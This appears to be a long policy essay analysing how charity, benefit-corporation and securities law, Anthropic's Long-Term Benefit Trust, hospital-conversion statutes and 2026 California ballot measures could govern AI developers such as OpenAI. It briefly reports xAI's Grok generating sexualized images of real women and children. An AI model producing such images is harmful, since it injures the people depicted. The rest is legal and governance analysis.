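Charity law applies to an AI developer only if it is a charity or a charity controls it, however dangerous its models are. Among the companies with the most capable models, only OpenAI meets that condition. A settlement with OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, however open the procedure, whereas SB 53 also covers its largest competitors.

The table sorts developers by legal form and lists who could go to court if the directors neglected the mission.

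| Legal form | Examples | Who can enforce the mission |
|---|---|---|
| PBC under a charity's control | OpenAI | The attorneys general of Delaware and California, through the Foundation; shareholders with a large enough holding |
| PBC with a special trust | Anthropic | Shareholders with a large enough holding; the company and some long-term shareholders can also enforce the trust |
| Other PBCs | Thinking Machines Lab, Inflection AI | Shareholders with a large enough holding |
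| Ordinary companies | Google, Meta, xAI (part of SpaceX) | Nobody, because no public mission binds the directors |
| US charities | Ai2, Arc Institute | The home state's attorney general, and sometimes those of other states where the charity operates |
| Foreign nonprofits | LawZero (Canada) | Mainly authorities in the home country |

Ordinary companies can also promise to do good. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the words had no legal force. Shareholders of such a company can sue directors who ignore a grave safety risk, as a Blue Bell shareholder did over listeria, but they sue over harm to the company rather than on the public's behalf.

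A developer can also change its legal form. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. The company gave up the status in 2024, at about the time Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission, and it didn't need an attorney general's permission. Few people noticed, and a year later *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) still grouped xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic as startups whose structures reflected concerns about AI safety. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

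### Why a public benefit corporation is not a charity

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is less like a charity than its name suggests. Its directors may sometimes choose profit over the public benefit, and under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter they owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Anthropic is a PBC whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, but someone who owns no shares can't sue if the directors neglect that purpose.

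An attorney general can't sue over it either. Section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires anyone who sues to hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company, and makes no exception for the state. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a corporation's charter for abusing its powers, but that remedy is drastic and doesn't give the attorney general regular meetings with the company or a right to review its plans.

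Anthropic's stock market listing made the shareholders' threshold much easier to meet. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, 2026, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Two percent of $2 trillion is $40 billion. At the opening price, the $2 million alternative is about 18,000 shares, or roughly a millionth of the company.

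Many investment funds could afford that, and so could a state's pension fund. A state that can't sue Anthropic as a charity regulator might therefore be able to sue as a shareholder. But pension trustees have to act for the retirees, so they could find it hard to justify a lawsuit that made Anthropic safer but less profitable.

Winning would also be difficult. Suppose Anthropic's directors read a report that a new model might help criminals attack hospitals, discuss it for a day, and decide that the benefits of release outweigh the risk. Under section 365, they have satisfied their duties if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." The decision could meet that last condition, because many sensible people might approve of the release.

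A director can own the company's stock and still count as "disinterested", because stock ownership doesn't by itself create a conflict of interest in balancing profit against the public. A director with $100 million in Anthropic shares could vote on the release. Unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, so shareholders would usually have little chance of winning damages from the director.

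McDonnell and Rozenshtein concluded that a benefit corporation can "treat the public as a mere pretext" and that the form will do little to stop this. They seem right about enforcement, but they underrate the protection the form gives directors who want to put the public first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run it, he said, the price was so high that refusing would have breached their duties. A PBC's directors would have more freedom to refuse.

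Section 363 also bars a charity from becoming a PBC by merging with one. Leaving the PBC form is easier. Delaware's PBC rules require no special majority, so a company can normally drop its public benefit if its directors propose the change and holders of a majority of the votes approve it, although its certificate can require more. No public official reviews the decision, whereas OpenAI must notify two attorneys general before its PBC changes its mission.

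### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the PBC form "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders." It created a trust to address this. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees should have no financial interest in the company. They hold special stock that carries no right to profits but generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors.

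The trustees share power with Anthropic's seven co-founders, whose own special share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic therefore has close equivalents of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, but it has made no agreement with a charity regulator to keep them.

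The trust's legal form explains why. Most trusts hold property for particular people, such as the founder's grandchildren, and a charitable trust holds it for the public. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware allows for almost any achievable aim, charitable or not. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that the trustees must make sure Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission.

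A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so someone else has to enforce it. Morley and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's trust can be enforced by the company itself or by groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. That is an odd choice for a body whose job may be to resist the company and its shareholders. If the trustees became too timid to replace a reckless board, the people best placed to complain might be happy with that board. The arrangement makes more sense as a way to protect investors from trustees who abuse their power.

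Shareholders can do more than sue. When Anthropic set up the trust, a large enough majority of them could change its terms without the trustees' consent, although the required majority was to grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders didn't like. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

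That may be better for safety than letting outside investors overrule it, since the founders have talked about AI risk for years. But it weakens the trust in a dispute with the founders, where an independent check would matter most. At OpenAI, employees and investors can't vote away the Foundation's control of the PBC.

The trustees have also been slow to use their power. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) reported in early October that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board had been vacant since May. That left the board with three trust directors and three others, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could normally break a tie. Nothing suggests that the board split this way on a safety decision. But if the trust were a charity, an attorney general could have asked the trustees why they had left the seat empty for months.

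Outsiders know less about the trust than about OpenAI's agreement with California. loops noted that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and that the trust didn't have to file anything itself. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still called the trust opaque.

### Could an attorney general enforce the trust?

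Delaware's attorney general could argue that the trust is charitable regardless of what its lawyers called it. Its purpose includes the long-term benefit of humanity, which is close to the OpenAI Foundation's purpose. Humanity is also the kind of indefinite class that attorneys general represent. If a judge agreed, the state could probably enforce the trust even if its terms left enforcement to the company and its shareholders.

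The argument that Anthropic's trust is a charitable trust would probably fail, mainly because a charitable trust must serve only charitable purposes, and Anthropic's trustees have to consider profit too. They also hold only stock with no economic rights, so there is no charitable fund to misspend.

The wording of Delaware's purpose-trust statute, as posted by Counsel Stack, is a further obstacle. A person the trust doesn't name as an enforcer can ask a court to appoint one only if they have an interest "other than a general public interest," which is the interest an attorney general ordinarily represents. The statute also lets a trust give its chosen enforcer the exclusive right to sue. Whether Anthropic's trust does this depends on the trust agreement.

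California's attorney general would have an even weaker claim. Although Anthropic has its offices in San Francisco, its lawyers added an administrative trustee in Delaware so that Delaware's courts and law would govern the trust.

Charity law might reach Anthropic's shares by another route. The company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, according to Ortutay. That stake would be worth about $100 billion at the valuation from the first day of trading. If the fund is a charity, an attorney general could supervise how it spends the money. The fund would also own far more than the $2 million in shares it would need to sue Anthropic's directors over the public benefit.

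The attorney general would still have much less power over Anthropic than the states have over OpenAI. If judges followed the New York ruling on charities' unpaid dividends, the attorney general couldn't sue Anthropic on the fund's behalf. The attorney general could press the fund's directors to act, but they might reasonably prefer to spend the fund's money on medicine rather than on a lawsuit against the company that provided the money.

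### Charities that build AI themselves

Attorneys general have the strongest authority over charities that develop AI without an attached business. One such charity is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle in 2014. It publishes language models along with their training data. Washington's attorney general could sue if Ai2's directors abandoned its purpose. This authority currently adds little to safety, because Ai2's models are much less capable than those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

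Size is a poor guide to danger in biology, however. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in Palo Alto, trained its Evo 2 model on the DNA of a huge range of species so that it could analyze and design genetic sequences. As a precaution, its researchers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. If a later project carelessly dropped that precaution, California's attorney general would have a simpler argument than in OpenAI's case, because making diseases easier to create would conflict with the charity's purpose of fighting disease. The state would still need a biologist's help to prove that the directors had been careless.

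LawZero is a Montreal organization that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 to build safer kinds of AI. A US state attorney general would have authority over it only if it did something like raise donations or hold charitable assets in that state. It started with about $30 million, far less than frontier developers spend.

Charity law therefore has the most power over developers that usually can't afford to build the most dangerous general-purpose models. OpenAI was an exception because it started a business to pay for its models and kept a charity in charge.

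### The effects of supervising one competitor

If only one leading developer has to satisfy charity regulators, it might fall behind less careful rivals. McDonnell and Rozenshtein worried about this before the 2025 agreements. They expected ordinary companies to raise more money and attract engineers with better pay or faster progress. A nonprofit developer could compete by becoming more like them, but this would defeat the purpose of its structure. They also thought caution by OpenAI or Anthropic would do no good if companies like Google or Microsoft moved ahead quickly.

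Money is less of a problem than it was, because investors now hold ordinary shares in OpenAI and the states' quarterly meetings cost the company very little. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its listing, CBS News reports, even though outside investors have little control over its board. This suggests that investors will accept limits on their power if the business is good enough, though it isn't direct evidence about OpenAI, because no charity controls Anthropic.

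Denmark's experience is also fairly encouraging. Nonprofit foundations have long owned large companies there, and studies that McDonnell and Rozenshtein reviewed generally found that these companies performed about as well as others, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. The evidence on whether they do more good for society is thinner. None of the studies examined the effects of a foundation delaying a product in a race like the one in AI.

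If OpenAI's committee delayed a model for six months, customers could buy Claude, Anthropic's AI, instead, and the most advanced research might also move to Anthropic, which doesn't plan to wait. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to help build better AI. He also reads the filing as a refusal to slow frontier development alone. The company is willing to host outside evaluators but wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

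How much this matters depends on the kind of danger. If all developers are rushing to build AI that nobody can control, slowing one of them may only change which one builds it first. But many accidents come from one company's own mistakes. Better isolation of OpenAI's tests would have protected Hugging Face regardless of what Google or Anthropic did. Charity regulators who supervise one developer therefore have more reason to ask about the security of its tests than to ask it to stop competing.

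Governments could also offset the handicap. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggested giving companies with strong safety governance a preference in government contracts or, at the extreme, letting only such companies develop AI, perhaps under a federal charter. Requiring a federal charter would solve the problem of covering only one firm, at least within the United States, but it would need an act of Congress.

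### What founders might learn from OpenAI

A founder who has watched OpenAI's dispute with two attorneys general, a hostile donor and dozens of campaign groups might conclude that starting as a charity is a mistake. The next laboratory with a public mission would then start as a public benefit corporation, and no attorney general would ever review its structure. Over time, tough enforcement against the few charities in the field could leave charity regulators with no AI developers to supervise.

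The timing suggests that founders had reached this conclusion for other reasons before Delaware opened its review in October 2024. Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked at OpenAI, chose a PBC in 2021, and Musk chose a benefit corporation for xAI in 2023. The need for capital is a better explanation. Fan and Nguyen describe how investors in a typical startup insist on board seats and preferred shares to reduce their risk, and a charity can't sell shares at all. LawZero, however, chose to be a nonprofit during the dispute over OpenAI.

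OpenAI also chose freely to be a nonprofit and gained a good deal from it. Donors gave it tax-deductible gifts when it had no product to sell. Its nonprofit status must also have helped it recruit researchers who could have earned more at Google, and it gave the public a reason to trust a new laboratory with an alarming ambition. OpenAI couldn't fairly complain about the supervision that came with these advantages.

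Weak enforcement would give founders a worse incentive. If OpenAI could have left the charity behind for a modest payment, any new laboratory would do best to collect donations, avoid taxes and turn into a company once the technology became valuable. Future donors would then have good reason to keep their money. Losing a few charitable startups seems less harmful than that, especially if they were only going to stay charitable until they succeeded.

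A more realistic worry is that charities will move their work into companies early, while it still looks too small to interest an attorney general. Ai2 spun off the startup Xnor.ai in 2017, and Apple bought it about three years later, reportedly for around $200 million. There was nothing wrong with that, and charities often license their research for good reasons. But if a regulator waits until a laboratory is worth billions, the charity may already have given up control.

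### What attorneys general use against everyone else

For developers not controlled by a charity, attorneys general mostly rely on consumer protection law and on acting in large groups. In August 2025, they sent a letter about children's safety to about a dozen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They warned that the companies would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children.

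In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They asked the companies to let independent auditors test models before release and publish the results without company approval. Nothing in California's memorandum with OpenAI is as demanding, but OpenAI has to comply with it. The companies could ignore the attorneys general's request unless one of them was prepared to sue.

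Such pressure can work quickly when the harm is obvious. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing sexualized images of real women and children. California's attorney general opened an investigation and, two days later, ordered the company to stop. By the end of the month, another 35 attorneys general had written to xAI. The company restricted the feature, but foreign governments were also pressing it, so the change can't be credited to the states alone. This method would be harder to use against a model that might help someone attack a power grid, because there would be no victims to point to before an attack.

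Attorneys general have also tried cooperating with AI companies. In November 2025, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, set up a task force with OpenAI and Microsoft to identify new risks and agree on basic safeguards. It could spread technical knowledge to small states that can't hire experts, and its work isn't limited to charities. But companies take part voluntarily, and the safeguards may be ones that OpenAI and Microsoft already had.

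States can also use securities law against AI developers listed on the stock market. Under the Martin Act, New York's attorney general can sue a company for misleading investors without proving that it meant to deceive them. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic all have public shareholders now, so the attorney general could sue any of them over a false statement to investors about safety testing. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's filing downplayed the dangers of AI quite a lot, and an investigator might look into that kind of criticism.

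A state would need to prove more than an overly optimistic tone to win, though. New York sued ExxonMobil under the Martin Act in 2018 over how it had described the costs of future climate rules, and lost at trial the next year because the state hadn't proved that the company misled reasonable investors. The law also protects people who buy shares, so a developer that told them frankly about a dangerous testing program would face little legal risk under it.

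## How charity review of hospitals became statutory regulation, and whether AI could follow

Attorneys general can sue an AI developer under consumer and securities law, but those laws don't give them a say when a charity plans to transfer a laboratory to investors. A legislature could give them that say. Many states did so for hospitals in the 1990s, after nonprofit hospitals and health insurers began seeking for-profit status, often because they needed capital.

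Advocates had this history in mind when they wrote to Bonta about OpenAI. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets*, they wanted him to have the charity's assets properly valued and reserved for the public, as in the state's earlier conversions.

### Blue Cross of California

The largest of those conversions involved Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of the shares. The restructuring brought Blue Cross $517 million, according to the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*.

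California law required a nonprofit that became a for-profit company to compensate the public for its years of tax exemption, normally by giving its full value to a charitable foundation. But Blue Cross remained a nonprofit that owned most of a for-profit company, and state regulators at first approved the arrangement without requiring a charitable payment. OpenAI's restructuring raises the same difficulty because its nonprofit did not become a for-profit company either.

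In 1994 the state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, decided that the deal had failed to protect the charity's assets, according to Consumer Reports (2013). Blue Cross offered $100 million, which Gary Mendoza, the commissioner in charge, thought was far too little for the value the insurer had built up as a charity, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. By September, Blue Cross was proposing a foundation with more than $2 billion, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. Regulators eventually made Blue Cross dedicate its whole 80% stake in WellPoint to charity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996).

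In 1996 more than $3.2 billion, 32 times the first offer, went to two new foundations. The California Endowment received an initial $900 million and the California HealthCare Foundation about $2.1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. The attorney general's office set minimum spending requirements for the Endowment. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004) reports that the regulator hired independent consultants to value the company and advise on how the foundations should be run.

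Mendoza got this result after the state had already approved the 1993 deal and public shareholders had bought in. He didn't have to undo their purchases, because the charity still owned most of WellPoint and needed his approval to complete its own conversion. Advocates want Bonta to review OpenAI again in the same way, and in May 2026 they asked him for an independent valuation of the Foundation's assets before the company's stock market listing, according to the Economic Security Project. But he has less leverage than Mendoza had, because the October 2025 memorandum doesn't require his approval for the listing.

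The Blue Cross case is also a better guide to protecting charitable money than to protecting safety. The two foundations became wealthy and independent but had no lasting control over the insurer. That suited a charity devoted to health care, because the foundations could pay any clinic to provide it. Not for Private Gain argued of the December 2024 plan that money could not replace control in serving OpenAI's mission.

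### From charity law to hospital statutes

Attorneys general at first reviewed hospital deals under general charity law, as Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings later did with OpenAI. In 1996, for example, Michigan's attorney general persuaded a judge to block a nonprofit hospital system in Lansing from entering a joint venture with Columbia/HCA, then the country's largest hospital company.

When a sale did go ahead, attorneys general relied on the doctrine of *cy pres*, which requires charitable money to go to a purpose as close as possible to the original one. The proceeds from a hospital might pay for free care or health screening in the same area. Attorneys general in California, Ohio, Massachusetts and New Hampshire gained experience with this approach, and their national association turned it into a model law in July 1998. By 2016 at least 25 states had their own statutes or regulations,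 according to Carlson and Calder.

Under general charity law, an attorney general must decide whether a deal serves the charity's own purpose, as California's Supreme Court held in the osteopathic college case. The model law added a second test, whether the deal is in the public interest. Under the new laws, attorneys general could therefore also consider how a sale would affect poor patients or the wider health care system.

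This second test made them much more like health regulators. It also gave them a good answer to anyone who questioned their authority over health policy, since the legislature had granted it.

### How California reviews a hospital sale

California passed its hospital statute in 1996. A nonprofit that wants to sell a hospital to a for-profit company now goes through roughly these steps:

1. The nonprofit notifies the attorney general in writing and submits the terms of the deal. It can't complete the sale without the attorney general's written consent.
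2. For larger hospitals, an independent consultant studies how the sale would affect health care in the area. The state can charge the nonprofit for the cost of its experts.
3. The attorney general holds at least one public meeting in the hospital's county.
4. The attorney general normally decides within 90 days, using criteria in the statute. These include whether the price is fair, whether insiders profit, where the proceeds will go, and whether patients will still be able to get care.
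5. The attorney general consents, refuses, or consents with conditions.

A typical condition requires the buyer to keep the emergency room open for a set number of years or to keep accepting patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Carlson and Calder describe some more inventive ones, such as giving the community a right to buy the hospital back or a share of the profit if the buyer quickly resells it.

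### The Daughters of Charity sale

These conditions can be strict enough to end a deal. In 2014 the Daughters of Charity Health System, a struggling Catholic group with six California hospitals, agreed to sell them to Prime Healthcare, a for-profit chain. Kamala Harris, then the state's attorney general, consented in February 2015 but attached a long list of conditions. Prime had offered to keep the hospitals open for five years, and Harris wanted several of them to maintain emergency and other services for ten.

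Prime withdrew and sued Harris in federal court, claiming she had set impossible terms to please a health care workers' union that opposed the company. A judge dismissed the suit. The accusation resembles the complaint about Pennsylvania's attorney general in the Hershey case, and it shows that people can still suspect political motives under a statute with criteria and public meetings. The statute makes that suspicion easier to examine, though, because anyone can compare the attorney general's decision with the consultant's report that accompanies it.

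That December, Harris approved a different deal, which put the hospitals under the management of an investment firm, BlueMountain Capital. The hospital group went bankrupt in 2018, and one of its hospitals, St. Vincent Medical Center in Los Angeles, closed in January 2020. An attorney general can order a hospital to stay open, but the order has little effect once the hospital can't pay its nurses. Similarly, an AI developer can keep a promise to fund safety work only if it has the money.

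### How the OpenAI review differed

The OpenAI review covered some of the same ground as a hospital review, but with far fewer rules.

| | Hospital sale under California's statute | California's review of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the deal | The attorney general can refuse consent | The attorney general would have had to sue |
| Legal test | Listed criteria, including the effect on patients | The charity's own purpose |
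| Public meeting | At least one, in the hospital's county | None required |
| Impact report | Independent report for larger hospitals | None required |
| Time for the decision | Normally 90 days | No fixed period; about a year and a half in practice |
| Safety or service conditions | The attorney general can impose them | OpenAI had to agree to them |

Bonta's review of OpenAI took much longer than the hospital statute would have allowed, so the lack of rules didn't make it hasty. He could also have chosen to hold a public meeting or commission a safety report. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026), which describes the state's existing powers over charities, notes that his department may already seek an independent appraisal of a charity's assets. An independent safety report would have been especially useful because advocates could have checked the memorandum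 against it.

The treatment of directors differed even more. According to Carlson and Calder, after a hospital sale the attorney general will require that the foundation receiving the money share no directors or managers with the buyer. At OpenAI, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of its business. The agreements with the states allow this, though those directors must attend annual training on their duties to each board, according to Not for Private Gain.

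A hospital foundation only has to spend its money well, but the OpenAI Foundation has to control a company, and a few shared directors can help it learn what the company is doing. It doesn't need most of its directors to sit on both boards for that, and a training session is a weak substitute for having independent directors.

### Where hospitals are a poor guide

States wrote hospital conversion statutes after dealing with many similar cases. *Health Philanthropy*, from the USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy, reports that health care conversions created more than 20 foundations in California alone, with over $7 billion in assets. Legislators could see which terms had worked and expect the law to be used again. A conversion statute for AI would be based on one case, OpenAI's, and might never apply to another company of that size.

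Hospitals are also easier to supervise than AI laboratories. Anyone can see whether an emergency room is open, and patients mostly live close enough to come to a meeting and describe what they would lose. Researchers can measure results too. In 2014 the health researchers Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 American hospitals that had become for-profit with similar hospitals that hadn't. The converted hospitals' finances improved more, and there was no clear difference in death rates. The study doesn't show whether the conditions set by attorneys general helped. But researchers can at least compare death rates, while nobody has a similar figure for how close a laboratory came to losing control of a model.

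Health departments also license and inspect hospitals, so an attorney general who reviews a sale doesn't have to set standards for surgery. Carlson and Calder note that in some states, a buyer that breaks the conditions of a sale can lose the hospital's license. AI developers have no equivalent license. An attorney general could use the safety frameworks required by SB 53 as a starting point, but those vary from company to company.

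An AI conversion statute would therefore work best on questions that don't require a technical standard, such as who appoints the safety committee, how many staff it has and whether the charity keeps control.

### Assembly Bill 501

California had a chance to write such a law while Bonta was still reviewing OpenAI's plans. On March 24, 2025, Diane Papan, a Democratic assemblymember, rewrote AB 501, a minor bill about nonprofit paperwork, to stop large technology charities from becoming businesses. The bill, which didn't name OpenAI, applied to a "startup venture capital nonprofit," defined partly as a charity with at least $100 million in combined revenue over any five-year period, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025).

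Such a charity could not have transferred more than $100 million in assets to an acquiring company in a single transaction. It also could not have turned itself into a public benefit corporation or any other business. According to CalMatters' *AB 501* (2026), which collects the bill's versions, the attorney general would have had to take "all necessary action" to enforce these bans.

Supporters argued in *New Bill AB 501 to Prevent OpenAI’s Non-profit Conversion* that the bill would hold OpenAI to its commitment to build safe AGI for everyone. Marcus reported in *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit* that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun and the law professor Lawrence Lessig signed a petition for it. Russell and LeCun disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is, so their support suggests that people could back the bill without agreeing on the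 risks.

It lasted ten days. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reported that on April 3 Papan replaced all the language about nonprofits with rules about liens on aircraft, without announcing the change. The bill later changed subject again and became law in September 2026, tripling the maximum penalty for filing false liens to $15,000. Legislators never debated the original version, so there is no vote to show how much support it had.

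AB 501 was much blunter than the hospital statutes, because it would have given the attorney general no power to approve a deal or improve its terms. It might not have stopped the October 2025 restructuring, since OpenAI's nonprofit stayed a nonprofit. A court would have had to decide whether removing the cap on investors' returns counted as a transfer of the charity's assets. If the court decided it did, the old structure would have remained, with the nonprofit in control of the whole business. Many critics wanted that, but OpenAI might have lost some of its funding.

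### The 2026 ballot initiatives

California voters can also pass laws directly if a proposal gets enough signatures to go on the ballot. On December 1, 2025, two people filed proposals that would have gone well beyond hospital-style review.

Poornima Ramarao filed the more detailed one. She is the mother of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI whistleblower who had died, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, a group whose backers were anonymous, supported the measure. As first filed, it would have let a new state board reverse conversions made since January 1, 2024, including OpenAI's, according to Ballotpedia. An amended version in January 2026 set out a whole system for supervising a converted charity and its business. Ramarao's *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (2026) included these rules:

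- **Standards.** A board of seven experts would decide what a company's promise to benefit humanity requires in practice. Anyone could propose a standard, and the board would have to give written reasons for its choice.
- **Directors.** At least three-quarters of the charity's directors would have to be independent of the business, and no more than one could sit on both boards.
- **Control.** The charity could not give up its control of the business without a court's approval.
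- **Earlier promises.** Breaking an agreement with the attorney general, such as the October 2025 memorandum, would violate a statute.

The measure would also have required a covered company to get the board's approval before materially expanding the capabilities of its advanced AI, according to the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities* (2026). This rule would have applied whenever OpenAI wanted to build a much stronger model, whereas hospital statutes apply when an owner wants to sell. It would in effect have been a licensing system that covered companies because of their history as charities.

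Some of this was well designed. The rules on directors addressed the overlap between OpenAI's boards, and the public process for setting standards was more open than the private talks of 2025. But the measure defined "safety and security" to include environmental sustainability, the fair distribution of economic benefits and the protection of democratic institutions. Under that definition, a board could have justified regulating almost anything OpenAI did on safety grounds.

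Evading the measure could have cost up to $20 million, and a company that broke its agreement with the attorney general could have owed at least the full market value of its assets. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, doubted that every provision would be constitutional. It estimated the measure's cost at millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, possibly reaching the low hundreds of millions. Fees and penalties would have covered most of that cost, and OpenAI would probably have paid a large share because the measure applied to so few companies.

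Alexander Oldham filed two other proposals the same day. One would have created a commission to approve AI companies' plans for serving the public, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*. According to the official summary, the commission would have covered only nonprofits and public benefit corporations incorporated under California law. Read literally, that would have excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, which are Delaware corporations.

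His other proposal would have created an AI safety commission with the power to license companies' AI capabilities, audit them and fine them, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. This was closer to how governments regulate aircraft and medicines. Because it didn't depend on charity law, it could have covered developers that had never been charities.

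OpenAI fought back by asking the state's campaign watchdog to investigate Oldham's ties to the technology industry, and it questioned whether he was connected to Ramarao's supporters. Oldham said he had never heard of the coalition and had written the proposals himself with help from chatbots, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). He dropped the proposals in late February.

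Ramarao's measure needed 546,651 signatures and failed to get them by its August deadline, according to the California Secretary of State (2026). The failure is weak evidence of what voters thought of the measure, because collecting that many signatures usually takes millions of dollars. Two initiatives on AI and child safety also failed that summer. The attack on Hugging Face might have helped the campaign, but OpenAI disclosed it on July 21, when the measure could no longer qualify for the November ballot.

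In 2026 the California legislature passed AB 2221, which updated the state's charity supervision law. The bill concerned charitable fundraising, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2221* (2026), and did not address AI charities that want to become businesses.

### What a conversion law could still change

Suppose that in 2028 the OpenAI Foundation trades its Class N shares, which let it appoint the company's directors, for $50 billion in ordinary stock. The stock could pay for a lot of medical research, but the Foundation would no longer control the company.

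Under the October 2025 memorandum, the attorney general would have 21 days to study the deal and persuade a judge to stop it.

Under a law modeled on the hospital statute, OpenAI would have to wait for the attorney general's consent. The attorney general would have about 90 days to decide, and independent AI researchers could report on who would be able to halt a dangerous model once the Foundation had lost control. OpenAI's staff, outside scientists and the public could comment at a meeting. If the attorney general refused, OpenAI would have to sue, as Prime did.

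Such a law could also apply to smaller charities, like Ai2, before they move valuable research into a company. Legislators would need to set the threshold carefully, because a charity would struggle to get its research used if it had to wait three months to license each piece of software. Limiting the rule to transfers of control, or to models above a certain level of capability, would avoid most of those delays.
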